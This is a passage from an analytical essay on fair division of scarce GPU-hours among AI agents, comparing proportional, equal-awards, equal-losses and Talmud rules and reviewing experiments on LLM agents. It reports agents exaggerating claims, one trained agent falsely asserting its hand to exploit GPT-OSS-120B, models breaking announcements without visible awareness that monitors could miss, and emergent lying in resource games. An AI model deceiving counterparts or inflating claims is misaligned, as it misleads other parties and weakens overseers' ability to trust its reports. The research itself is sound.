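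That theorem assumes that claimants always want more, as they would with money. A has no use for more than 40 hours, so it would exaggerate only until its award reached 40. It would claim about 67 hours under the proportional rule, 80 under CEL or the Talmud rule, and its true 40 under CEA. All four rules would then give A 40 hours and B 60, which is the CEA split.

If spare hours are worthless, no agent can gain by exaggerating its claim under CEA. A claimant that receives its whole claim doesn't need more, and one that receives less gets the common amount λ however much more it claims. This is an advantage of CEA when nobody can check what agents need. It disappears if an agent can sell spare hours, lend them to another job or keep them as a safety margin.

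### Making false claims costly

When claimants want more than they are due, suitable costs on their claims can still lead them to report truthfully. In the model of Zumer and colleagues, each claimant has a true entitlement and can report any figure up to the estate. Each unit claimed up to the entitlement costs t to prove, and each unit beyond it costs f, where f is at least t. Each claimant tries to maximize its award minus these costs.

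Whether agents claim honestly depends on the *marginal gain*, the amount by which an award rises when its owner claims one more hour. If the cost of proving a true hour, t, is more than that hour adds to the award, the claimant does better by leaving it out. If the cost of claiming a false hour, f, is less than that hour adds, the claimant does better by lying. Under a given rule, therefore, no claimant in any possible claims problem gains by omitting true hours or adding false ones exactly when t is no higher than the rule's smallest marginal gain and f is no lower than its largest.

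Under the contested garment rule, A's award is half of its own claim plus half of the part of the estate that B does not claim. Each extra hour A claims therefore always adds half an hour to its award, so A has no reason to misstate its claim as long as t is at most ½ and f is at least ½. Suppose A's true claim is 40 hours, t is 0.2 and f is 0.6. If A claims 40, it receives 20 hours and uses the equivalent of 8 on proof, for a net gain of 12. If it claims 60, it receives 30 but uses 8 to prove the true part and 12 to support the false part, for a net gain of 10. If it claims only 20, it receives 10 and uses 4, for a net gain of 6.

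Under the proportional rule, the gain from claiming one more hour varies with both claims. With claims of 40 and 100, B's last hour adds only about 0.2 hours to its award. If B lost 0.3 hours for each hour it had to prove, it would do best to claim about 75 of its 100 hours. If A claimed only 1 hour, B's hundredth hour would add about a hundredth of an hour, since B would get nearly everything anyway. For a claimant with 2 hours facing another with 99, the gain is close to a full hour. Any fixed loss from proving an hour, however small, will therefore discourage some true claims, and only a penalty of at least a full hour per false hour will deter false claims in every case.

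CEA fails in a simpler way. B receives 60 hours whether it claims 60 or 100, so it will leave out the last 40 if proving them takes any effort. A's claim is met in full, so each false hour it adds, up to a total claim of 50, would bring it a full hour more. The table gives the limits for N claimants, with losses measured in hours per hour claimed.

| Rule | Highest cost of honest proof | Lowest cost of a false claim |
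|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 1 |
| CEA | 0 | 1 |
| CEL, three or more claimants | 0 | 1 − 1/N |
| Contested garment, two claimants | ½ | ½ |
| Talmud variant that switches at 1/N of each claim | 1/N | 1 − 1/N |

The contested garment rule allows the widest range of costs of any rule for two claimants. Suppose each agent in turn raises its claim from 0 to 100 while the other's claim stays at 100. Their awards start at 0 and end at two amounts that add up to 100. The 200 additional hours claimed therefore bring 100 hours of awards, an average of half an hour per hour claimed, so the smallest marginal gain can't exceed ½ and the largest can't be below it. Only the contested garment rule has a marginal gain of ½ throughout, so no other rule allows the full range.

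With more than two claimants, the rule that tolerates the widest range of proof costs is a relative of the Talmud rule. It equalises awards until each claimant has 1/N of its claim, where N is the number of claimants, and equalises losses after that. The ordinary Talmud rule, which switches at half the claim, doesn't tolerate any cost of proof once there are three claimants. If all three claim the whole estate, each gets a third, and any of them could claim slightly less and still get a third.

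The requirements of even the best rule become hard to meet in a large group. With ten agents, an honest agent can lose at most 0.1 hours to proof for each hour it claims, and a dishonest agent must lose at least 0.9 hours for each false hour. The checks would have to take little of an honest agent's time and be very good at catching dishonest agents.

Proving claims also uses up part of what there is to share. If proof takes the equivalent of 0.2 hours for each hour claimed, honest claims of 40 and 100 hours use up the equivalent of 28 of the 100 hours available. If both agents truly needed 100 hours and proof took half an hour per hour claimed, it would use up all 100. Stricter checks may also burden honest agents more, so Zumer and colleagues favour the rules that can keep everyone honest with the lowest penalty for lying. The contested garment rule and its extension also do best by this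 measure.

The case against the proportional rule is about the worst possible claims problem, which weakens it. For claims of 40 and 100, the rule keeps both agents honest if proof costs at most about 0.2 and a false hour costs at least about 0.51. A cluster owner who knows roughly how large claims usually are could set costs that work. The assumption that nobody claims more than the estate also matters. If B's full 120 counted, its claimed hours above 100 would add nothing to its share under the contested garment rule, and B would have no reason to prove them.

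The evidence for a computing job does not need to cost more as the claim grows. A log from an earlier run may prove a need for 120 hours at the same cost as a need for 40. Zumer and colleagues leave such fixed costs to future work.

### Splitting and merging claims

An agent can also present a true total in a misleading form. In the earlier example, B's owner can split its 120 hours among three agents. The cluster then receives four claims of 40 hours, and every rule that treats equal claims equally gives each of them 25 hours. B's owner can gain from this split under CEA, but splitting can leave it worse off under other rules.

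| Rule | B as one claimant | B as three claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 75 | 75 |
| CEA | 60 | 75 |
| CEL | 90 | 75 |
| Talmud | 80 | 75 |

Merging has the opposite effect to splitting, so three separate owners with 40-hour jobs would gain under CEL or the Talmud rule by posing as one agent. Under the Talmud rule, however, a claimant gains by splitting when the estate is less than half the total claims. With 60 hours to divide, B would get 40 as one claimant and 45 as three.

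O'Neill showed that, given a few basic axioms, the proportional rule is the only one under which claimants can never gain by merging their claims or by splitting one claim among several claimants. This matters more for software agents than for the creditors of a failed bank, because an owner can start another copy of an agent in seconds.

But the proportional rule only gives this protection if the copies' claims still add up to 120. If nobody checks claims and every agent may claim up to 100 hours, ten copies of B can claim 1,000 hours between them. If A also claims 100, the copies get about 91 of the 100 hours under any rule that gives equal claims equal shares. Unchecked exaggeration turns every such rule into an equal split per agent, which rewards whoever runs the most agents. To prevent this, the divider has to verify the needs, or find out who owns each agent and add up each owner's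 claims.

### Agents that learn to ask for everything

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a game that applies the proportional rule to requests. In the Trust-and-Split version, two players share ten coins each round. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If the requests add up to more than ten, the game cuts them in proportion. It reveals both hands before the next round.

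The players earn the most together, 100 points a round, when all ten coins go to the winning hand. If both always ask for ten coins, each gets five, and together they earn only 55 points a round.

Piche and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model plays many games and training makes its more successful moves more likely. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximise their own scores. The models learned to play greedily in every game tested. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

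Other training objectives gave different results. The table shows average points per round for versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model.

| Trained on | Opponent trained on | Its points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| own score | own score | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| joint score | joint score | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| joint score | own score | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
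| Advantage Alignment | own score | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the joint score did almost perfectly with each other but lost badly to greedy ones. *Advantage Alignment* instead trains an agent to help its opponent when recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and to work against its opponent when they have gone badly. The resulting agents mostly cooperated, stopped when the other side asked for too much, and resumed when the other side cooperated again. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to earn as much as it could against one of these, the new agent learned to cooperate. However, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and the method failed on another model, Olmo 3 7B.

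A model that hasn't had such training may believe false claims. Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, run at low reasoning effort. The trained agent's score rose and its opponent's fell. The trained agent sometimes insisted that its scissors beat the other side's rock, which would mean it valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

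The theorem about unchecked claims predicts the greedy outcome, in which both players state the maximum and split equally. The game is only an analogy to the GPU problem, because a coin is worth something to both players and neither has a limited need. The cooperative agents also learned after every round whether the other side had told the truth, so they could respond in the next one. Agents sharing a cluster might not learn this, though the number of GPU-hours a job actually used could help show whether its claim was true.

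### Requests, penalties and prices

A penalty for excessive requests doesn't help much if everyone shares it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had five agents, which handled images, text, video, code and voice, request computing power from one server. The server could supply 20 teraflops per second in each round, and each agent could request between 2 and 8. If the total was above 20, the server divided 20 by the total, squared the result, and multiplied every request by that number. Five requests of 4 would be met in full. Five requests of 8 would get each agent only 2 and waste half of the server's capacity.

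Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. One told agents to prioritize their own task quality over avoiding cuts by the server, one reversed the order, and one gave both goals without ranking them. The agents played five rounds and learned each time how much the server had cut. The cuts were smaller when the prompt prioritized avoiding them or left the goals unranked, but none of the prompts eliminated them. Some agents kept their requests high and left others to reduce theirs.

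The cutting rule explains a lot of this. If the other four agents request 4 units each, a fifth that requests 8 gets about 5.6 units instead of 4, while the others drop to about 2.8. If the other four request 8 each, the fifth gets 2 units by also requesting 8, but only about 1.2 by requesting 4. Whatever the others do, an agent gets the most by requesting 8. In the model of Zumer and colleagues, by contrast, the penalty falls on the claimant who lied. Huang and colleagues conclude that prompts are not enough and that such systems may need hard limits or better coordination. A smaller change would be to cut only the requests that exceed an equal share, as CEA does.

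Another way to restrain claims is to charge for them. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested the Kelly mechanism, which engineers developed for sharing network capacity, in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of the total bids. This is the proportional rule, except that agents pay more for larger claims.

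Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, receives half the resource and gains 0.5 after paying. If the values differ, each agent's equilibrium share is its own value divided by the sum of both values, so an agent that values each hour three times as much as the other does would get 75% of the hours. Unlike free claims, bids carry some information about value. But they also reflect how much money the owner has, and the value of an hour isn't the same as the number of hours needed. If an hour were worth the same to A and B, the mechanism would give each 50 hours, and A would have to bid less to avoid paying for 10 it can't use.

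When Yao and colleagues told Gemini agents to maximise their gain in the current round only, the agents' bids converged on the equilibrium. In a different prompt, the researchers explained that everyone saves money if all bids fall by the same factor, and advised the agents to bid low and punish opponents who bid high. The bids then fell, in one case to 0.1 and 0.2, and the pairs eventually came close to the highest joint gain.

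This is weak evidence that the agents cooperate of their own accord, since the prompt recommended the strategy. It also doesn't show that cooperation improves the division. If both agents cut their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, each still receives half. They save at the seller's expense, and the cost meant to discourage large claims nearly disappears.

### Broken announcements

An agent may also announce what it will do. For example, B may say that it will stop at 60 hours and leave the rest for A. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to such announcements in six games for three to five players. In one game, each of N players takes up to five fish from a lake, and everyone gets nothing if the total catch exceeds 3N. The prompt included the model's own public announcement and those of the other players, followed by a request for its actual choice.

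On average, the nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from about 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Shi and colleagues classified these departures by who would benefit if everyone else kept to their announcements. The percentages below show how often a model made each kind of departure when the game allowed it.

| Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | Share of opportunities taken |
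|---|---|---|
| gains | no harm | 72.9% |
| gains | harm | 38.4% |
| no gain | benefit | 27.7% |
| no gain | no benefit | 19.3% |

When departing from what they had announced was profitable, the models were about half as likely to do it if it harmed the group. In the fishing game, they often caught fewer fish than they had announced so that the lake wouldn't collapse, and few people would object to that. The overall rate of 56.6% therefore overstates how often the models acted badly.

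The experiment may also overstate how often models would break their own word. The researchers assigned the announcements, and the rules told each model that its goal was to maximise its payout. A model might treat an announcement it chose and wrote itself as more binding. However, another model read the explanations and found little or no sign in most departures that the model was aware of breaking an announcement. A monitor that looks for deceptive reasoning could miss most such cases. If A leaves hours unclaimed because B promised to take only 60, A would be safer with a reservation that the cluster enforces.

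Agents may lie even when their instructions don't mention lying. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for industrial and military resources while drawing on a common environment. The agents could declare their next attacks. Some made false declarations without permission to lie, and explicit permission mainly increased bluffing and misdirection rather than attacks on neighbours they had promised to spare. The declarations still lowered the risk of extinction, even though some were false. Agents depleted the environment less when they received a record of how well their neighbours' past declarations had matched their actions. This game differs greatly from dividing GPU-hours, but a cluster could easily keep a similar record of stated and actual needs.

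### Crowding and unused capacity

Agents can also use a shared resource badly without overstating anything. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. In each round, server A could process six jobs and server B two. If too many agents chose a server, a lottery decided which jobs it processed, and the agents that lost had to try again.

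In a control test, both servers worked throughout, and agents running on GPT-6 Luna could see an accurate count of the requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 agents went to server A. The ten it rejected all moved to server B, and the eight still waiting after that all went back to A. The group completed 14 jobs in three rounds, although the servers could have processed all 16 in two. The counts had led everyone to make the same move at once. When the agents couldn't see the counts, most rejected agents retried A, and the group finished sooner.

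In the main experiments, server A failed and then recovered while a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. Ezaki and colleagues first tested whether agents would try the server anyway. Under the basic instructions, or with a reminder of the existing rules, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not try it in any of 1,152 decisions. When given a 69-word explanation of how the server could recover and a more detailed status report, Luna tried it in 58% of decisions and Haiku in 99%.

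Ezaki and colleagues then showed the remaining agents a record of a successful request to server A. Nine jobs were left for the final round, and the servers had room for eight. With the explanation of recovery, all nine Haiku agents chose server A in all 24 trials, so only six jobs got done and server B went unused. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A had a two in three chance of success there and was certain to succeed at B. All five models they tested left some capacity unused after seeing such a record.

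Exaggeration can't explain this, because each agent asked only for the one job it had. The agents received the same information and reasoned in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues therefore gave each agent a number without saying what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups spread over both servers when their members had different numbers, and they completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number. This suggests that honest claims may not be enough to use a resource fully if nobody coordinates who goes where.

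All of these requests come from simulations, not from records of live systems whose agents share a budget or quota. Piche and colleagues mention one real incident, in which crawlers collecting training data for language models overloaded small code-hosting sites and took some of them offline. The crawlers raced for shared capacity much as B would at the head of the queue, but they didn't state any claims, so the incident can't show whether deployed agents exaggerate. A cluster's logs of the hours its agents requested and the hours their jobs used would be much better evidence.

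## Which division norm agents should use by default

Agents that state their claims honestly can still disagree about which rule divides the hours fairly. Suppose A's agent uses constrained equal awards (CEA) and asks for 40 hours, while B's agent uses the proportional rule and asks for 75. Both rules are reasonable and both agents have applied them correctly, but they are asking for 115 hours in total and only 100 are available. If neither gives way and unallocated hours lapse, all 100 are lost.

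Each agent would rather accept the other's rule than get nothing. The table shows what happens if both name their figures at the same time.

| | B asks for 60 | B asks for 75 |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for 40 | 40 and 60 | no deal |
| A asks for 25 | 25 and 60, with 15 hours unclaimed | 25 and 75 |

Each agent should insist on its own rule if it expects the other to yield, and yield if it expects the other to insist. When neither knows what to expect, there is an equilibrium in which A insists 20% of the time and B insists 37.5% of the time. Both insist in 7.5% of cases, and talks fail. In half of all cases both yield, and the 15 disputed hours go unclaimed. On average A gets 25 hours and B gets 60, the same as each would get by always yielding.

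A shared default would prevent this. A default here is the norm that agents follow until someone gives them a reason or an instruction to depart from it. It would also let owners predict roughly what their agents will get, and it might protect people with weaker agents, who got worse prices in Anthropic's marketplace. But any of the rules would provide these benefits if everybody used it, so they aren't a reason to choose one rule over another.

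If nobody chooses a division norm, agents may end up with a default anyway. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, note that the two main standards for connecting agents, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, specify how messages travel but not whether the resulting deals are efficient or fair. More than 150 organisations have adopted Agent2Agent. Albayaydh and Zhao expect that whatever the models happen to do will become standard practice.

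The agents must agree on the numbers they put into a rule as well as on the rule itself. Suppose both accept the proportional rule, but A's agent believes that B's job needs only 70 hours. A's agent will then ask for 36.4 hours, B's agent will still ask for 75, and the demands will again add up to more than 100.

### Agents trained on different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of failure before language model agents were common, focusing on companies that train agents separately and then let them meet. In one of their games, two players gain only if they choose the same concert. Bach is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. Choosing Bach gives the largest total, choosing Stravinsky gives the most to whoever does worst, and tossing a coin between them gives average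 payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the largest product and are therefore the Nash bargaining solution. An impartial person could defend any of the three, and Stastny and colleagues call a conflict between such principles *normative disagreement*.

Small learning programs were trained on a repeated version of this game and on a game in which two players collect coins on a grid, then paired with programs that had trained separately. In these two bargaining games, separately trained programs did slightly worse than programs trained together if they pursued the same principle, and much worse if they pursued different ones. Separately trained programs typically cooperated in two comparison games that have one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

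In the grid game, some programs also treated moves based on a different principle as cheating. Joint moves produced the highest total but benefited one player more, so a program that aimed for equality would sometimes let the player who gained less collect a coin alone to compensate. A program that maximized only the total could treat this as a breach and retaliate. A's agent might likewise mistake B's request for 75 hours for greed when B is applying a rule it thinks is fair.

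Stastny and colleagues' remedy was a *norm-adaptive* program, which has a list of principles it is willing to follow. If its partner seems to be following a different principle on the list, the program picks again from the list at random. It retaliates only against behaviour that it still counts as cheating. In the concert game, pairs of these programs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principles in common.

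In the GPU example, A's list might contain CEA and B's might contain the proportional rule, while both lists might include a rule that guarantees each agent 20 hours and divides the rest in proportion to unmet claims. The agents could then settle on that shared rule, which gives A 30 hours and B 70.

A flexible agent can be exploited, though. If A accepts either CEA or the proportional rule and B accepts only the proportional rule, A gets 25 hours and B gets 75. B's owner therefore has a reason to deploy an agent that accepts few rules, and if A's owner reasons the same way, the original clash returns. Stastny and colleagues think this trade-off between robustness and exploitability is fundamental. Flexibility still makes sense for A, which gets 25 hours instead of none, but B gains more from it.

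The programs in these experiments also knew each other's rewards, which real agents usually don't. Language model agents could partly make up for this by saying which rule they are using. B can explain that 75 hours is 62.5% of its need and that A would get the same percentage, and A can check the arithmetic. But B can also choose whichever rule gives it the most hours and use that rule to justify its proposal.

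Later work with language models comes close to this problem, but none of the experiments gave two agents rival division rules and a common stock to lose. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to discuss which principles to use. The agents in Deck and colleagues' experiment agreed on principles, but before they knew which position they would occupy. In Chaki and colleagues' hospital debates, only one of the two agents had an ethical theory to follow. Chaki and colleagues also describe a 2026 project in which Anantaprayoon and colleagues trained pairs of identical models to negotiate towards one common objective. This removes normative disagreement in advance, so it can't show how agents would resolve it.

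### Proportion to verified claims

Legal practice and much of ordinary opinion support the proportional rule. Under insolvency law in many countries, unsecured creditors of the same rank receive the same fraction of what they are owed, and most of Cappelen and colleagues' student arbitrators seemed to share this ideal. The rule also has a simple rationale for debts. A provider that sold 160 hours but can deliver only 100 made the same promise about every hour, so it should deliver the same fraction of the hours owed to each buyer.

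Broome's theory extends this to claims in general, but requires satisfying them in proportion to their *strength* rather than their size. B's claim is three times as large as A's, but it isn't three times as strong if A is forecasting a flood and B is testing advertisements. Insolvency law makes a similar distinction by ranking secured creditors, and often employees with unpaid wages, ahead of everyone else.

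A defender of the proportional rule can keep it and adjust the claims. One way is to rank them by kind and divide proportionally within each rank, roughly as the law does. Another is to weight them. If each hour of the flood forecast counts double, the claims become 80 and 120, and the proportional rule gives A 40 hours and B 60. This matches the CEA split, but only because of the weight chosen. A divider who is free to choose the weights can justify almost any division as proportional, so unless the claims are all of one kind, the rule determines much less than it seems to.

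Requiring *verified* claims encourages owners to keep good records, but it needs some care because it is hard on an honest owner whose job is too new to have any. If B can prove from its logs that it needs 70 hours but has no evidence for the other 50, counting only the 70 gives it 63.6 hours.

### Equal awards up to the claim

CEA helps small claims most. Suppose A's 40 hours are for ten small laboratories that need 4 hours each, and each has its own agent. CEA meets all ten claims and leaves B with 60 hours. The proportional rule gives each laboratory 2.5 hours and B 75, so all eleven owners get less than they claimed, whereas under CEA only B does. CEA also lets an agent answer the most natural complaint in such disputes, that someone else got more, because no owner whose claim is cut gets fewer hours than anyone else. If hours beyond what an owner needs are worthless to it, it gains nothing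 by exaggerating its claim.

However, an agent with a small claim may be neither weak nor needy. Equal awards would give a large company with a 40-hour job everything it asked for, and a hospital with a 120-hour job only half. Giving agents equal awards treats people equally only if the agents represent similar interests, but one agent may represent a hobbyist and another a thousand patients.

One reply is to count people instead of agents. If B works for three researchers who need 40 hours each, there are four equal claims, and CEA gives the proportional split of 25 and 75. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on whether a large claim belongs to one party or several, a factual question that agents can ask each other. If the 120 hours are for one person's project, counting people gives B nothing extra, and the two rules still conflict.

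### Halving what is in dispute

The Talmud rule makes most sense when claims contradict each other. Suppose A's record reserves 40 particular hours for A, B's record reserves all 100 for B, and only one record can be valid for the 40 hours they both cover. If nobody can tell which, each side has an even chance of being right, so a correct ruling would give each an average of 20 of the disputed hours. The rule therefore gives A 20 hours and B 80, including the 60 that A doesn't claim. For two claimants, the rule also works across the widest range of costs for proving claims, so it suits settings with imperfect evidence.

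The Talmud rule's consistency between pairs would be convenient in a system without a central divider, because any two agents can check their awards without consulting the others. But the proportional rule and constrained equal awards (CEA) are also consistent, so consistency supports the Talmud rule only if one already accepts halving the disputed part.

However, one agent's need doesn't contradict another's, and the same is true of debts. A "concedes" 60 hours only in the sense that it has no use for them, and it hasn't admitted that B has a right to them. Treating the two needs as competing ownership claims gives A half of what it needs and B two thirds.

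One could reply that A should consider more than one shortage. The Talmud rule gives small claimants more than the proportional rule does when the estate is less than half the total of the claims, and less when it is above half. With 60 hours to divide, A would get 20 under the Talmud rule instead of 15. An owner who expects both severe and mild shortages would gain in some and lose in others, and might accept the rule as a balanced bargain. This is a decent argument for agents that share a cluster for years, but a weak one for an owner with one job this week.

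### Basic needs first

Each of these rules either treats the first hour of a claim as no more important than the last or draws a distinction unrelated to the job. If A needs 20 hours for an acceptable result and B needs 70, it seems sensible to secure those 90 hours before arguing about the other 10. In Deck and colleagues' main comparison, both people and model agents chose a guaranteed minimum more often than any other principle.

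But an agent can't apply "basic needs first" until someone sets the minimums, and owners have an incentive to call more of their claims basic. With minimums of 20 and 70 hours and the rest divided in proportion to unmet claims, A gets about 22.9 hours. If A's owner insists that all 40 hours A claims are basic, the minimums add up to 110. Cutting them in proportion then gives A about 36.4 hours, over 13 more than before.

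Setting the minimums before anyone knows about a shortage would make this harder. For example, the cluster could record a minimum when each project starts, after a trial run at reduced size. It is easier to test whether 70 hours give an acceptable result than to show what that result is worth. If the recorded minimums add up to more than the estate, the agents would still need a further rule, such as serving the most urgent job first or drawing lots.

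### The greatest total benefit

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, recalls the economist John Harsanyi's argument that someone who is equally likely to be any of the people concerned, and who wants the best result on average, will choose the arrangement with the greatest total benefit. Suppose an hour is worth 2 units to B and 1 to A in half of all weeks, and the reverse in the other half. The table shows the average weekly benefit under three norms.

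| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 40 | 130 | 170 |
| Proportional | 37.5 | 112.5 | 150 |
| CEA | 60 | 90 | 150 |

Compared with proportional division, both owners gain, although in half the weeks A gets no hours at all. Compared with CEA, only B gains.

This reasoning holds only if an hour is sometimes worth more to A and sometimes more to B. If it is always worth twice as much to B, A never gets anything, and B's gains don't compensate A's owner. Neuman reports Rawls's version of this objection, that some people's gains can't simply make up for severe losses to others. In practice, an agent can also inflate the value of its hours even more easily than their number.

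Compensation could meet the moral objection. In the weeks when B's hours are worth more, moving A's 25 proportional hours to B means A loses 25 units and B gains 50. B could repay A 30 units, leaving both better off than under proportional division. The agents would need a means of payment, and the arrangement would favour whoever can afford to pay. If A and B work for the same owner, no compensation is needed because that owner bears the losses and enjoys the gains, so there is a strong case for choosing the division with the greatest total benefit.

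### No norm of the agent's own

Perhaps an agent shouldn't have a division norm at all. A's owner chose the agent to get a job done, and never asked it to decide what A and B owe each other. The surveys show that people disagree about this, and a model that quietly imposes one answer takes the decision away from the people it affects. The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, similarly warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants, or what society should choose, substitutes its own judgement for theirs (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

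On this view fairness comes from the setting, much as it does in a court, where each side has a lawyer who isn't expected to argue for the other. But a court also has a judge, rules of evidence and penalties for lying. Two agents negotiating over a cluster may have none of these, in which case the better negotiator tends to get more.

Instructions from owners can make this worse. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites bargaining research in which prompts that push agents to maximise their reward were linked to unfair outcomes, and enforcement by a third party only partly helped. It also cites earlier work in which training negotiators to maximise reward destroyed the symmetry between the two sides. The paper concludes that training alone can't secure compliance with a norm, so something outside the model has to enforce it during the negotiation.

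Albayaydh and Zhao tested such a check, which inspects each message against the rules of the negotiation before the other side sees it. They ran 30 negotiations per condition with two models. A structured procedure raised the agreement rate only slightly, from about 97% to 100% for one model and from 93.3% to 100% for the other. The checks also made the results less variable. They tried to test fair allocation among three parties as well, which is closer to a claims problem, but nearly every trial failed and they got no usable results.

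Even a perfectly obedient agent needs a default, because instructions don't cover every case. "Get my job the hours it needs" leaves open what A's agent should do when there aren't enough hours. So the disagreement is about how easily an owner should be able to override the default. An owner who says "hold out for all 40" is asking for something that at least one reasonable rule supports. It is harder to justify obeying an owner who tells the agent to claim 80 hours so that the proportional rule will yield 40.

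### What an agent owes the other side

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can follow the first of these instructions but not the second. Claude should generally follow a business's instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, giving less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do. A business could easily have a legitimate reason to want the full 40 hours. But Claude should also be honest with the other party in a negotiation, so it shouldn't invent a need for 40 hours.

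Under the constitution, Claude should also be considerate to the other side without representing its interests, which gives less guidance here. A considerate agent might listen to B's reasons, avoid pointless delay and still ask for everything. Or it might think that taking 40 hours from someone who is 60 short is inconsiderate. If B's agent is another AI, Claude should apply the same values it applies to people, though it may be suspicious of an agent that proves adversarial. Insisting on a different rule presumably doesn't make an agent adversarial, and the confusion in Stastny and colleagues' grid game shows why the distinction matters.

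Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a version that the company has since replaced, a model was supposed to consider the plausible preferences of third parties when interpreting a request, and to keep disruption to non-users small. A's agent could therefore read "get my job its hours" as a request for 40 hours and not for the whole cluster. The model also had to avoid acquiring resources without authorisation and could not accumulate computing power for its own ends, so keeping 10 spare hours just in case would be hard to justify.

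But the same document barred the model from adopting goals that its instructions didn't entail and from acting as an enforcer of morality. An agent that gave up 15 of A's hours because it preferred the proportional rule might violate those limits. It would be less likely to do so if it first told the owner what the rule implied and asked for approval.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care is now one of the five values and includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. This gives an agent a reason to follow a cluster's published or customary rule for shortages without being told to, but it helps little where no custom exists yet. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show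 what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Mowshowitz also notes that a user can now explicitly override the section on controlling side effects.

These passages limit how an agent may bargain more than they determine what split it should aim for. Anthropic has a reason for not being too specific. It warns in *Claude's new constitution* that rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated or when a model follows them too rigidly. An example would be a default that gave A 25 hours for a job that needs 40. The documents are also statements of intent, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match that intent.

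Loyalty and fairness probably conflict less than a single case suggests. Suppose A's owner knows before delegating that all agents on the cluster divide shortages in proportion to verified claims. The owner loses 15 hours this week compared with CEA, but gains whenever its job is the larger one. An agent that follows the default is then doing what its owner accepted, rather than being generous with someone else's hours, which is what Niszczota and Antoniou's respondents disliked. This defence doesn't apply to an owner who always has small jobs or who never heard of the default.

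### Facts that should change the default

The source of a claim matters most when an agent can separate the hours its owner paid for from the hours its owner needs or has asked for. Suppose B's owner paid for 60 hours, needs 90 and has asked for 120, while A's owner paid for all 40 of the hours it claims. If paid claims come first, they use up exactly the 100 hours available, and every rule gives A 40 and B 60, so the agents have no reason to argue about rules. If neither owner paid, the agents have to argue about needs.

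When nobody can check the claims, the choice of rule matters less, because exaggeration pushes all the classical rules towards an equal split. A simple alternative is to give each agent 50 hours and require it to return what it doesn't use. A returns 10 hours, B gets them, and the result is again the CEA split, without relying on either agent's claim. This works only if A returns the hours early enough for B to use them and can't waste them on something trivial.

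Before applying a rule, agents should also ask whether part of an award is any use. If A's job needs all 40 hours and B's gains something from every hour, the proportional split wastes the 25 hours it gives A, while CEA wastes nothing. Asking this gives A's agent something new to exaggerate, since "I need all 40 or none" is a strong argument and easy to make. An outsider can at least inspect whether a job can save its progress and resume later.

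Finally, a norm that suits an arbiter may be unreasonable for a party. Suppose the cluster's owner will impose a fifty-fifty split if talks fail. A is then sure of its 40 hours, and a proportional default would require its agent to give up 15 of them for nothing. An arbiter can disregard A's better fallback, because it has little bearing on who should get the hours, but A's agent can hardly do so without A's consent.

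Neuman argues that a language model might judge more impartially than a person because it has no class, income or biography to protect, but also warns that training can teach models to recommend bland compromises that hide real disagreement. An arbiter that always splits the difference between two rules rewards whoever names the more extreme one. If A argues for CEA and B for the proportional rule, such a model might propose the midpoint, 32.5 for A and 67.5 for B. If B had instead argued for constrained equal losses, which gives B 90, the midpoint would have been 25 and 75.

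It is also harder to distinguish a party from an arbiter when both agents run on the same model. A's owner and B's owner may each believe they have an advocate, but if the model has a strong default, both agents will start from the same split. The developer that trained the model has then decided the division, perhaps unintentionally.

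## How to test which norm an agent follows

The test proposed here is to give agents several claims problems under varied conditions and compare their splits with the classical rules to find out which norm the model follows by default. Most parts of the test come from published experiments.

### Numbers that separate the rules

If two rules prescribe the same split, an agent's split can't show which rule it follows. To calculate when this happens with two claimants, let a be the smaller claim, b the larger claim and E the estate, where E is less than a + b. We only need to compare what the rules give the claimant with the smaller claim, since the other claimant gets the rest.

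- If E is at most a, neither claimant concedes anything. The Talmud rule and CEA both give the smaller claimant E/2.
- If E is at least b, the smaller claimant gets the E − b that the other concedes, plus half of what both claim. This comes to (E + a − b)/2, which is also the CEL award.
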